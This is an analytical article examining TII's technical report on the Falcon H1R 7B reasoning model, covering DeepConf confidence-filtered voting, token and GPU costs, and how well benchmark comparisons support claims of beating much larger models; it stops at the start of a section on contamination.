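DeepConf sets a different threshold for each problem. It first runs 16 warm-up rollouts to the end and records the confidence score of each rollout's lowest window. Suppose these scores are 10.0, 10.5, 11.0 and so on up to 17.5. To keep the most confident 10%, DeepConf sets the threshold at their 90th percentile, which is 16.75. Only the two best warm-up rollouts, at 17.0 and 17.5, are above it.

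The model then starts the other 496 rollouts. After each new token, the software updates the window average and ends the rollout if the average is below 16.75. According to *DeepConf on vLLM*, a guide to the code, the check begins only when the window is full, so it can't end a rollout before 2,048 tokens.

Rollouts that finish above the threshold vote, each with its confidence as its weight:

V(a) = Σₜ C(t) × 1[answer(t) = a]

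Suppose the right answer to a problem is 204. If all 512 rollouts ran to the end, 200 would give 113, 180 would give 204 and the rest would scatter, so a plain vote would choose 113. Now suppose only 20 of the rollouts heading for 113 and 36 of those heading for 204 stay above the confidence threshold, with average confidences of 17.3 and 17.2 respectively. Weighting each vote by its confidence gives totals of 346 for 113 and 619 for 204, so the weighted vote chooses 204.

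Weighting the votes adds almost nothing here, since the surviving rollouts all have similar confidence. Fu and colleagues also found no average gain from weighting. Over 23 combinations of model and test, plain voting and voting weighted by average confidence both averaged 83.0%. Keeping only the 10% of rollouts whose least confident window scored highest raised the average to 84.4%. Chaabane and colleagues tried five ways of counting the votes and got nearly the same accuracy from each.

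A threshold based on 16 rollouts is imprecise. If it sits at the second-highest value, about 12% of later rollouts should survive on average, but by chance the share could easily range from 2% to 26%, which leaves between about 10 and 130 voters on any one problem. In practice, this imprecision seems to do little harm. Fu and colleagues tried 8, 16 and 32 warm-up rollouts, and accuracy usually stayed within a percentage point of what they got by filtering completed rollouts.

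The original method also saves tokens by stopping sampling altogether when one answer has at least 95% of the total weight. TII describes a fixed budget of 512 rollouts, so it appears to have left this rule out. For DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024, the rule cut Fu and colleagues' total from 151 million to 78 million tokens with no loss of accuracy. TII could probably have reported much lower token totals by using it.

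### Which rollouts TII kept

Chaabane and colleagues write that they set the threshold at the "η-th percentile" of the warm-up scores, with η at 10% "for aggressive filtering". Taken literally, that is the 10th percentile, which would be 10.75 in the example above. But 14 of the 16 warm-up rollouts would then pass, so the filtering would not be aggressive.

In the DeepConf paper, η is the percentage of rollouts to keep, and the threshold is the (100 − η)th percentile. Keeping 10% therefore sets the threshold at the 90th percentile. Fu and colleagues call this version DeepConf-low and the version that keeps 90% DeepConf-high. Scorio, a separate software library that includes the method, follows the same rule and keeps 10% by default.

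Fu and colleagues ran three of the same models with 512 rollouts, 16 warm-ups and no rule for stopping the sampling. The token totals below, in millions, nearly settle the question.

| Model and test | Plain voting (original authors) | Keeping the top 10% (original authors) | TII's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 355 | 151 | 145.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 401 | 185 | 174.5 |
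| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 232 | 150 | 138.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 277 | 178 | 177.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 200 | 140 | 134.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 243 | 169 | 174.8 |

TII's token totals are within 8% of those for keeping the top 10%. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, keeping the top 90% took 194 million tokens, compared with TII's 134.4 million. TII almost certainly used the 90th percentile and described it wrongly. Anyone who follows the report as written would stop far fewer rollouts and use many more tokens.

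### The results with 512 rollouts

TII tested six models on both AIME years, GPQA-Diamond and the 39 AMO-Bench problems whose answers a program can check. AMO-Bench has 50 problems in total, all at olympiad level or above. The reported accuracies are for the answers chosen by vote.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | AMO-Bench (39 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon H1R 7B | 96.7% | 96.7% | 70.2% | 35.9% |
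| Qwen3-32B | 86.7% | 86.7% | 70.1% | 28.2% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus-14B | 86.7% | 83.3% | 73.2% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 90.0% | 82.8% | 59.9% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.0% | 80.0% | 60.9% | 15.4% |
| Nemotron-H-8B | 53.3% | 43.3% | 61.1% | 7.7% |

The token totals, in millions, include the text of rollouts that DeepConf stopped.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | AMO-Bench (39 problems) |
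|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon H1R 7B | 89.8 | 95.1 | 452.3 | 216.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 134.4 | 174.8 | 460.0 | 364.8 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus-14B | 123.9 | 145.9 | 613.0 | 276.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 145.5 | 174.5 | 454.9 | 487.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 138.3 | 177.2 | 451.3 | 320.0 |
| Nemotron-H-8B | 156.0 | 166.8 | 355.0 | 279.4 |

Falcon H1R scored highest on all three mathematics tests and used the fewest tokens on each. Over the two AIME years it solved 58 of 60 problems, against 52 for Qwen3-32B, which has more than four times as many parameters. On AMO-Bench it led by 14 problems to 11, a gap small enough to be luck. TII gives a standard deviation of 1.5 points for the voted scores, which is less than half of one AIME problem and presumably covers only repeated runs on the same questions.

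The AMO-Bench result doesn't show whether voting helped. Falcon H1R scored 36.3% with single attempts, slightly more than its 35.9% with voting, but the first score covers all 50 problems and the second only 39. TII doesn't publish a single-attempt score for the smaller set.

TII generally allowed 64,000 tokens per rollout, but only 40,000 for the two Qwen3 models and 32,000 for Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus-14B, because those models can't handle longer texts. Their token totals therefore leave out any reasoning that would have gone past these limits.

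A few of the percentages don't match a whole number of correct answers on the full test. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B's 82.8% on AIME 2025 matches 24 out of 29 problems, but the test has 30. Three GPQA-Diamond scores fit 197 questions but not the full 198. TII may have lost a question in each of these runs, or averaged several runs for some models. If a question is missing from the AIME run, the model's true score is either 80.0% or 83.3%, still far behind Falcon H1R.

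### The token saving

Chaabane and colleagues say in their introduction that Falcon H1R used 38% fewer tokens than DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025. Their own table gives a larger saving:

AIME 2025: 1 − 95.1 / 174.5 = 45.5%

AIME 2024: 1 − 89.8 / 145.5 = 38.3%

The 38% figure is evidently for AIME 2024. On AMO-Bench, Falcon H1R used 56% fewer tokens than the same model. On AIME 2025, it used 35% fewer tokens than Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus-14B, which used the fewest of the competing models.

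Falcon H1R does not save tokens on GPQA-Diamond. It used 452.3 million, while DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B used 454.9 million and Qwen3-8B used 451.3 million, and TII says the totals can vary by 5%. Nemotron-H-8B used 355 million, over a fifth less than Falcon H1R. Chaabane and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that Falcon H1R generates "substantially fewer tokens" on all benchmarks. The saving holds for competition mathematics, the subject that dominated both stages of the model's training.

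TII attributes the token saving partly to well-calibrated confidence, meaning that the model is unsure when it is about to make a mistake. The token totals can't confirm this because DeepConf sets the threshold so that only about one rollout in ten passes, and it would stop most of the others even if confidence were unrelated to correctness. How early they stop depends on when their confidence dips. A low total can also mean that the model's complete rollouts are short.

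Falcon H1R probably used fewer tokens than DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025 both because it wrote shorter rollouts and because DeepConf stopped them sooner. Its total works out at about 6,200 tokens per rollout, including the stopped ones. If complete rollouts average 20,000 tokens, as they did during reinforcement learning, a plain vote would take about 307 million tokens, and DeepConf saved about 69% of that. For DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the plain vote took 401 million tokens, and DeepConf with the same fixed budget saved 54%. The 307 million and 69% figures are rough estimates because TII has not published the average length of Falcon H1R's complete AIME rollouts.

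### What a voted answer costs

Falcon H1R's 95.1 million tokens on AIME 2025 come to about 3.2 million for each of the 30 problems. At the 1,500 tokens per second per GPU that TII measured with 64 answers at once, one problem takes

3,170,000 / 1,500 ≈ 2,110 seconds

or about 35 minutes of one GPU's time. The whole contest takes nearly 18 hours. A single rollout of 20,000 tokens would use 13 seconds at the same rate, so the vote costs roughly 160 times as much as one attempt.

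| Test | Tokens per problem | GPU time per problem |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3.0 million | 33 minutes |
| AIME 2025 | 3.2 million | 35 minutes |
| GPQA-Diamond | 2.3 million | 25 minutes |
| AMO-Bench | 5.6 million | 62 minutes |

These times are approximate. TII measured the speed on rollouts of about 32,000 tokens. Stopped rollouts are much shorter, so their caches are smaller and generation could be faster. But the software also has to return the top 20 probabilities for every token, which adds some work.

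Qwen3-8B used 5.9 million tokens per AIME 2025 problem and runs at little more than half Falcon H1R's speed, so each problem would take it about two hours. Falcon H1R uses fewer tokens and generates them faster, so this method would take it between a quarter and a third of that time.

More GPUs shorten the wait only up to a point, because DeepConf can't set its threshold until all 16 warm-up rollouts finish. The slowest of them could run to 64,000 tokens, and a user would have to wait for it even with hundreds of GPUs.

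Most users wouldn't need 512 rollouts. In one of Fu and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 80.6% with single attempts to 87.9% with DeepConf and 32 rollouts, and to 89.5% with 512. Using 32 rollouts gave about four-fifths of the gain with 7.5% of the tokens. With Falcon H1R, 32 rollouts would take perhaps 400,000 tokens per problem, or under five minutes on one GPU. Chaabane and colleagues report results only for 512 rollouts, so it's unknown how much of Falcon H1R's gain would remain with 32.

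### The comparisons TII left out

TII doesn't report a score for plain majority voting, which would show how much of the improvement comes from DeepConf. Results for other models suggest that the amount varies a lot. These are Fu and colleagues' scores with 512 rollouts, using the version of DeepConf that keeps the most confident 10%.

| Model and test | Single attempts | Plain vote | DeepConf |
|---|---|---|---|
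| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 83.0% | 86.7% | 92.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 76.9% | 82.3% | 86.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, GPQA-Diamond | 62.8% | 72.5% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 71.7% | 80.1% | 80.2% |

For Qwen3-32B, nearly all of the gain came from voting itself, and DeepConf scored slightly worse than a plain vote on GPQA-Diamond. Voting itself probably also accounts for much of Falcon H1R's 13.6-point gain on AIME 2025. DeepConf reduced the compute needed for the vote, but TII's results don't show that it made the vote more accurate.

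TII's table also leaves out GPT-OSS-20B and Apriel-1.5-15B-Thinker, the two larger models that came closest to Falcon H1R in single attempts at mathematics. Fu and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B with DeepConf, and it scored 95.7% on AIME 2024 and 96.1% on AIME 2025, using 111 and 121 million tokens. A plain vote did about as well. Falcon H1R's 96.7% is level with those scores, and it used somewhat fewer tokens, even though Fu and colleagues stopped sampling once the votes agreed and TII apparently did not. Matching a larger model's accuracy is a good result, but TII's table shows Falcon H1R ten points ahead of the best rival it includes on AIME 2025.

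The rival models' voted scores on GPQA-Diamond may be too low. Fu and colleagues tested three of the same models as TII, apparently with the same method, and got very different results. They averaged their results over 64 repetitions, each drawing from a pool of 4,096 sampled answers per problem.

| Model | AIME 2024: original authors / TII | AIME 2025: original authors / TII | GPQA-Diamond: original authors / TII |
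|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 92.5% / 90.0% | 86.4% / 82.8% | 71.7% / 59.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.5% / 80.0% | 78.1% / 80.0% | 65.2% / 60.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.5% / 86.7% | 80.2% / 86.7% | 73.0% / 70.1% |

The AIME differences go both ways and amount to one or two problems each. On GPQA-Diamond, however, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B scored almost 12 points lower in TII's run than in Fu and colleagues'. The model's single-attempt scores were close, at 61.4% in TII's run and 62.8% in Fu and colleagues', so the gap seems to come from the voting. Voting over 512 rollouts slightly lowered the model's score in TII's run, which is hard to believe when Fu and colleagues found a gain of nine points.

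One possible cause is that TII first ran Math-Verify on the answers and only then looked for a boxed answer, as the original code does. GPQA-Diamond answers are letters, and a parser built for mathematics might misread some models' formats more often than others'. TII gives no explanation, so this is a guess. If Fu and colleagues' scores are right, Falcon H1R's 70.2% would be behind both DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on this test, though it would still lead on AIME.

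### Where confidence filtering fails

DeepConf's main weakness is that a model can be confident and wrong. If a model repeatedly makes the same mistake with high confidence, the filter keeps those rollouts and removes ones with other answers. Fu and colleagues compared filtered and plain votes in 20 combinations of model and mathematics contest, using the best budget for each method. Keeping the most confident 10% of rollouts raised accuracy in 12 combinations, by up to 9.4 points, and lowered it in the other eight, by up to 4.7. The average gain was 1.2 points. Keeping the top 90% almost never changed accuracy by more than half a point.

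One of the failures involved Qwen3-8B, a model of about Falcon H1R's size, on the same test, AIME 2025. With 512 rollouts, it scored 82.6% in a plain vote, 77.9% after filtering by the lowest window, and 74.0% after filtering by average confidence. GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, fell from 92.9% to 80.3% on another contest when Fu and colleagues filtered by average confidence, but by less than a point when they filtered by the lowest window. Neither a model's size nor its general ability seems to predict where filtering will lower accuracy, so TII would need to compare filtered and plain votes to rule this out for Falcon H1R.

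Confidence near the start of a rollout is also uninformative. When Fu and colleagues filtered by confidence in the first 10% of each rollout, average accuracy fell to 81.9%, below that of a plain vote. The model is mostly restating the problem and trying out plans there. Filtering by the last 10% worked best, at 84.6%, but a system can't measure that until it has generated the whole rollout. Using the lowest-confidence window is slightly less accurate but lets the system stop a rollout early.

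The filter needs many rollouts. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested DeepConf-style filters with 128 completed rollouts per question and found that they hardly changed the result of a majority vote, except that keeping only the top 10% made it worse. That leaves about 13 votes, compared with 51 when there are 512 rollouts, and a few confident mistakes can decide such a small vote. The paper treats this as a limit on when aggressive filtering works, but still finds that confidence helps predict whether a single rollout is correct.

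DeepConf's settings also depend on answer length. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) had to shrink the window from 2,048 tokens to 64 for a small model's answers to grade-school problems, although Fu and colleagues say the method needs no tuning. With the original window, answers shorter than 2,048 tokens would never trigger the stopping rule in Fu and colleagues' code.

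*Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) checks a model's confidence more directly. It samples 16 rollouts per problem, ranks them by confidence, and has another language model grade the reasoning in the top ones. A model that reasons well but is most confident in its worst rollouts gets a low score. TII could use a test like this to support its claim about calibration without running hundreds of rollouts per problem.

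Voting of either kind also requires answers that a program can compare for a match. Two rollouts that end in 204 agree, but two correct programs for the same task may not share a single line, and two good essays won't either. TII used DeepConf only on mathematics and multiple-choice science, so its results don't show whether sampling 512 rollouts would improve Falcon H1R's programming.

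## How TII's benchmark results support the size claim

TII bases its claim about larger models on single attempts, without voting. It compared Falcon H1R with seven other models on 13 tests, and the claim covers the five largest models. Falcon H1R scored higher than those five in 24 of 25 comparisons on the competition mathematics tests, but in only 19 of 40 on the other eight tests, so the word "consistently" in TII's claim is wrong outside mathematics.

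### The 13 tests and how TII ran them

Four of the tests are AIME 2024, AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench v6 and GPQA-Diamond. The other nine range from mathematics to customer service.

| Test | Task | Attempts per question | Token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT25 | Problems from the February 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament | 16 | 65,536 |
| AMO-Bench | 50 problems at olympiad level or above | 16 | 65,536 |
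| MATH500 | 500 medium to hard competition problems | 1 | 32,768 |
| SciCode | Writing programs for scientific research | 1, in three runs | 65,536 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | Handling telecom support cases with a simulated customer | 3 | 32,768 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 47 tasks on a computer's command line | 3 | 32,768 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning questions from 14 fields | 3 | 32,768 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) | 2,158 extremely hard questions from the sciences and humanities | 1 | 65,536 |
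| IFBench | Following precise instructions on content and format | 1 | 32,768 |

SciCode splits each problem into sub-problems, and TII reports the share of sub-problems solved as well as the share of whole problems.

Chaabane and colleagues ran most of the rivals' tests themselves, using the settings each developer recommends. This gives all the models the same questions and grading. But poorly chosen settings can lower a rival's score, and TII had more reason to maximize its own model's score.

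Four scores, those of ServiceNow's Apriel-1.5-15B-Thinker and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on τ²-Bench Telecom and Terminal-Bench Hard, come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models independently. Scores on these two tests depend a lot on the setup. In *Apriel-1.5-15B-Thinker*, Radhakrishna, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) report that Apriel scored 57.8% on τ²-Bench in ServiceNow's own run and 68.4% in Artificial Analysis's. They attribute the gap mainly to a different judging model. Falcon H1R scored 25.4%, far below both figures.

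### The scores

All scores are percentages from single attempts. An asterisk marks scores from Artificial Analysis. For SciCode, the first score is for sub-problems and the second is for whole problems.

| Test | Falcon H1R 7B | Nemotron-H-47B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-OSS-20B | Apriel-1.5-15B | Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus-14B | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 88.1 | 64.6 | 79.4 | 83.3 | 86.2 | 77.2 | 83.3 | 77.9 |
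| AIME 2025 | 83.1 | 51.4 | 71.0 | 84.4 | 80.0 | 71.2 | 75.8 | 65.8 |
| HMMT25 | 64.9 | 34.2 | 49.8 | 64.8 | 61.0 | 47.7 | 54.3 | 41.0 |
| AMO-Bench | 36.3 | 7.0 | 21.3 | 26.0 | 22.2 | 15.0 | 23.3 | 14.1 |
| MATH500 | 97.4 | 91.4 | 96.8 | 94.8 | 97.2 | 95.4 | 96.8 | 97.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 68.6 | 47.4 | 61.0 | 72.0 | 53.0 | 53.1 | 57.2 | 53.0 |
| SciCode | 28.3 / 3.9 | 26.1 / 4.6 | 36.4 / 9.2 | 34.9 / 6.2 | 31.9 / 8.2 | 29.8 / 7.2 | 22.2 / 2.6 | 28.3 / 6.7 |
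| τ²-Bench Telecom | 25.4 | 11.4 | 29.8 | 60.2* | 68.4* | 0.0 | 0.0 | 27.8 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 4.9 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 9.9* | 9.9* | 2.1 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 61.3 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 61.2 | 68.2 | 67.9 | 61.4 | 61.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 72.1 | 78.6 | 73.9 | 75.6 | 76.5 | 79.2 | 69.1 | 63.5 |
| HLE | 11.1 | 4.4 | 8.3 | 9.8 | 12.0 | 5.9 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| IFBench | 53.4 | 34.3 | 35.4 | 69.4 | 55.8 | 51.7 | 29.2 | 35.3 |

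Falcon H1R is clearly better than the two models of about its own size. It beats DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B on 12 tests and loses on 1. Against Qwen3-8B, it wins 10, ties 2 and loses 1.

Some of the gaps between models amount to only a few problems. On MATH500, Falcon H1R's lead of 0.2 points over Apriel is a single problem out of 500. On Terminal-Bench Hard, each model made 141 attempts, three at each of 47 tasks. Falcon H1R succeeded seven times, Qwen3-32B four times and Nemotron-H-47B twice. These counts are too low to be a good basis for choosing a model for command-line work.

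### The tally against the larger models

The tally counts a win wherever Falcon H1R has the higher score. For SciCode, it uses the sub-problem score. The last column counts differences of less than two points as draws, which is a rough way to discount the closest results.

| Rival | Multiple of Falcon's size | Mathematics (5 tests) | Programming and tool use (4) | General (4) | All wins (13) | Wins, draws, losses |
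|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus-14B | 1.8 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 9, 2, 2 |
| Apriel-1.5-15B | 2.0 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 4, 3, 6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2.8 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 3, 4, 6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.2 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8, 2, 3 |
| Nemotron-H-47B | 6.2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 12, 0, 1 |

(OpenAI gives GPT-OSS-20B's exact size as 20.9 billion parameters, which makes the multiple 2.8.)

Falcon H1R does best against the largest rival and worst against two of the smaller ones. Parameter count is evidently a poor guide to how strong these models are, so the size multiples in TII's claim are less impressive than they sound.

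The losses are mostly in knowledge and tool use. All five larger models beat Falcon H1R on MMLU-Pro, and three of them lead it by six points or more on GPQA-Diamond. This is expected, because a model with fewer parameters has less room to store facts. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the same reason for GPT-OSS-20B's weaker results on knowledge questions. Chaabane and colleagues consider the weakness a reasonable trade-off for better reasoning.

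On SciCode, Falcon H1R beats only one of the five other models, Nemotron-H-47B, when scored by sub-problems, and none of them when scored by whole problems. This fits poorly with TII's size claim, because SciCode combines programming with scientific reasoning and has little to do with tool use.

### Nemotron-H-47B and "seven times"

The upper end of TII's range depends entirely on NVIDIA's Nemotron-H-47B-Reasoning. The next largest rival is Qwen3-32B, at 4.2 times Falcon H1R's size.

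Nemotron-H-47B performs weakly in TII's 13 tests. Qwen3-8B, which has about a sixth of its parameters, beats it on 11 of them. TII could therefore have made nearly the same size claim about Qwen3-8B, a model it presents as much worse than Falcon H1R.

NVIDIA built the model largely for speed. According to NVIDIA's *Introducing the Nemotron-H Reasoning Model Family*, it generates text about four times as fast as Transformers of similar size. NVIDIA focused its reinforcement learning on following instructions, calling tools and being helpful, whereas TII focused on mathematics.

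TII may also have measured Nemotron-H unfavourably. NVIDIA reports that it scores higher than Qwen3-32B on every test outside programming, though Qwen3-32B has a slightly higher average. In TII's results, Nemotron-H scores lower than Qwen3-32B on everything except MMLU-Pro. The two companies may have used different tests, or TII's system prompt may have lowered the scores. Nemotron-H may answer without reasoning at length unless the prompt contains a tag that switches reasoning on, and TII doesn't say whether its prompt included the tag.

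NVIDIA had already overtaken Nemotron-H-47B, which Chaabane and colleagues call "the current leading hybrid reasoning model". *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* described a newer hybrid in August 2025. The 9B version scored 69.7% on AIME 2025 in the Artificial Analysis results that Radhakrishna and colleagues list, while TII measured 51.4% for the 47B model.

On 15 December 2025, three weeks before Falcon H1R came out, NVIDIA released another hybrid, which has 30 billion parameters and uses 3.5 billion for each token. Its model card, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano*, lists scores on nine of TII's 13 tests. Falcon H1R leads on two of them, LiveCodeBench and HLE, by half a point or less. It trails by six points on AIME 2025 and by 18 on IFBench. TII may have finished its testing before this model was available, but readers who take "leading hybrid" literally would misjudge Falcon H1R's competition.

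### The other four

The comparison with Qwen3-32B supports the claim better. Falcon H1R beats it by 12 to 15 points on AIME 2025, HMMT25 and AMO-Bench, by almost eight on LiveCodeBench and by 18 on IFBench. Its largest losses are eight points on SciCode and six on GPQA-Diamond. For someone who mainly wants mathematics and contest programming, Falcon H1R is the better choice of the two, with less than a quarter of the parameters.

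TII's comparison favored Falcon H1R because it used the original Qwen3 models, some of which Alibaba had updated in July 2025. Radhakrishna and colleagues list a score of 82.7% on AIME 2025 for the updated 4B model, which is within half a point of Falcon H1R with about half the parameters. The 4B model scored higher than Falcon H1R on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, and lower on HLE, LiveCodeBench and IFBench. The scores come from different testers, so small gaps mean little, but TII was not the only developer to get strong mathematics results from a small model.

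One of Falcon H1R's ten wins over Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus-14B is doubtful. TII's report gives both Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B a score of exactly zero on τ²-Bench, while the model card has no score for either. A model that completes no tasks may be failing to produce tool calls in the required format, which is a real handicap but a different one from poor reasoning. Without τ²-Bench, Falcon H1R wins on nine of 12 tests.

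Against Apriel, the result depends on whose measurements one uses.

| Apriel-1.5-15B score from | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| TII | 80.0 | 53.0 |
| ServiceNow | 83.7 | 71.6 |
| Artificial Analysis | 87.5 | 72.8 |
| Falcon H1R 7B (TII) | 83.1 | 68.6 |

A gap of almost 20 points on LiveCodeBench is far too large to be due to chance. The testers may have used different sets of problems, since LiveCodeBench has several versions and Radhakrishna and colleagues don't say which one they used. TII's settings may also have suited Apriel poorly. With either of the other two sets of scores, Falcon H1R's wins over Apriel drop from six to four, all in mathematics. ServiceNow trained Apriel without reinforcement learning, and the model can also read images.

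### GPT-OSS-20B and what counts as size

The size claim is hardest to defend against GPT-OSS-20B, which scores higher than Falcon H1R on seven tests and lower on six. Two of Falcon H1R's six leads are only 0.1 points, which on GPQA-Diamond equals one correct attempt out of 990.

TII may have underrated GPT-OSS-20B too. Users can set the model's reasoning effort to low, medium or high, which changes how long it reasons, and TII doesn't say which level it used.

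| GPT-OSS-20B score from | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, medium effort | 80.0 | 72.1 | 66.0 |
| OpenAI, high effort | 92.1 | 91.7 | 71.5 |
| Artificial Analysis, high effort | not listed | 61.7 | 61.7 |
| TII | 83.3 | 84.4 | 61.2 |
| Falcon H1R 7B (TII) | 88.1 | 83.1 | 61.3 |

With OpenAI's high-effort scores, Falcon H1R would lose all three of these tests and keep only four wins, one of them by 0.1 points. But on AIME 2025, the Artificial Analysis figures are no higher than TII's and are 30 points below OpenAI's, for what should be the same model at the same setting. On LiveCodeBench, TII measured 72.0% for GPT-OSS-20B, while NVIDIA lists 61.0%. There is no sign that TII lowered GPT-OSS-20B's scores across the board, but results vary enough between testers that a lead of a few points in one table can disappear in another.

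Whether GPT-OSS-20B is larger than Falcon H1R depends on which parameters are counted. GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has 32 alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router picks four of them for each token. The model therefore has 20.9 billion parameters in total but uses only 3.6 billion, called active parameters, for a given token. Falcon H1R uses nearly all of its 7.59 billion parameters every time, so it needs about twice as much computation per token.

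Nor does Falcon H1R save memory in its standard 16-bit form. OpenAI stores the experts at 4.25 bits per parameter, so the released model is slightly smaller than Falcon H1R's. Its KV cache is smaller as well. Half of its 24 layers look back only 128 tokens, so their cache soon stops growing. The other 12 each store keys and values for eight heads of 64 numbers, which at 16-bit precision comes to

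12 layers × 8 heads × 64 numbers × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes = 24,576 bytes per token

| | Falcon H1R 7B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 7.59 billion | 20.9 billion |
| Active parameters | nearly all | 3.6 billion |
| Released model, in binary gigabytes | 14.2 | 12.8 |
| Cache per token | 45,056 bytes | 24,576 bytes |

The 8-bit version of Falcon H1R, at 7.9 gigabytes, takes up less space than GPT-OSS-20B. Neither model clearly uses fewer tokens per answer. OpenAI says GPT-OSS-20B writes more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per AIME problem at high effort, and Falcon H1R's answers averaged about 20,000 during reinforcement learning. GPT-OSS-20B has nearly three times as many total parameters as Falcon H1R, but it is smaller on most of the measures that determine the memory and computing needed to run a model.

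### How the launch post differs from the technical report

TII left GPT-OSS-20B out of its launch post. The post calls Falcon H1R's 68.6% on LiveCodeBench the "highest of all models", although the technical report lists GPT-OSS-20B at 72.0%. The post also names Apriel, at 80.0%, as the next best model on AIME 2025, although GPT-OSS-20B scored higher than Falcon H1R. On AMO-Bench, leaving out GPT-OSS-20B increases Falcon H1R's lead from 10.3 points to 13.

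TII published the missing scores in both the technical report and its model card, but a reader who saw only the launch post would get the ranking wrong.

The post also gives averages for three groups of tests. Falcon H1R has the highest "code and agentic" average at 33.95%, ahead of Qwen3-32B at 33.40%. TII averaged only LiveCodeBench, SciCode and Terminal-Bench Hard. It left out τ²-Bench Telecom, an agentic test (one in which a model takes actions over many steps) on which Falcon H1R is far behind Apriel and GPT-OSS-20B. The TII press release that Aletihad printed uses the same three tests and rounds the average to 34%.

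These are the averages with GPT-OSS-20B included, first for the post's groups and then with τ²-Bench added.

| Model | Mathematics | Code and agentic, as in the post | Code and agentic, with τ²-Bench | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon H1R 7B | 74.0 | 34.0 | 31.8 | 49.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 70.7 | 38.9 | 44.3 | 54.0 |
| Apriel-1.5-15B | 69.3 | 31.6 | 40.8 | 53.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 66.7 | 26.9 | 20.2 | 41.3 |
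| Qwen3-32B | 63.7 | 33.4 | 32.5 | 46.2 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus-14B | 61.3 | 28.3 | 21.3 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.2 | 27.8 | 27.8 | 41.1 |
| Nemotron-H-47B | 49.7 | 25.0 | 21.6 | 43.5 |

Falcon H1R keeps first place in mathematics. In code and agentic tasks, it drops to second when GPT-OSS-20B is included and to fourth when τ²-Bench is also included. Even in the post's own version, its lead over Qwen3-32B is small. If it had completed four of the 141 attempts on Terminal-Bench Hard instead of seven, its average would have been 33.2%, below Qwen3-32B's.

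The technical report describes Falcon H1R as second best on IFBench, but its table shows higher scores for both GPT-OSS-20B and Apriel.

TII makes a more modest claim on its product page, and that claim fits the results better. TII says Falcon H1R 7B matched or came close to models with up to twice its parameters in general reasoning, and is the best model under 8 billion parameters in code and agentic tasks. Phi-4 and Apriel, which are about twice its size, have general averages two to four points higher.

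### Choosing the model with the tests that judge it

TII used three of the 13 tests (AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench v6 and GPQA-Diamond) to choose the mathematics-only version of the model, so luck in that choice may have inflated the scores.

The usual remedy is to choose the model using one set of questions and report results on another, or at least to test the chosen model again. TII seems to have done neither. On all three tests, the final scores match, to a tenth of a point, the best scores TII observed for that version while choosing. New samples would almost certainly have changed at least one score, so TII most likely reported the same measurements twice.

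The other tests also influenced training decisions. TII rejected a second training stage on programming because of the average score across the wider set, and it used AIME 2024 to choose the sampling temperature for training. But luck could raise the scores much less through these decisions than through picking the best score on a particular test.

Selection probably makes little difference to the number of wins. Suppose it added two points to each of the three scores, which is the upper end of what picking the luckiest of five equally good versions would add on AIME. Without those points, Falcon H1R would still beat Apriel on AIME 2025 and Qwen3-32B on LiveCodeBench in TII's table. Of its 43 wins against the larger models, it would lose only the one over GPT-OSS-20B on GPQA-Diamond. ServiceNow did something similar with Apriel, using both AIME years and GPQA-Diamond to compare two possible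 teachers, although the choice hardly affected the scores.

### The contamination check

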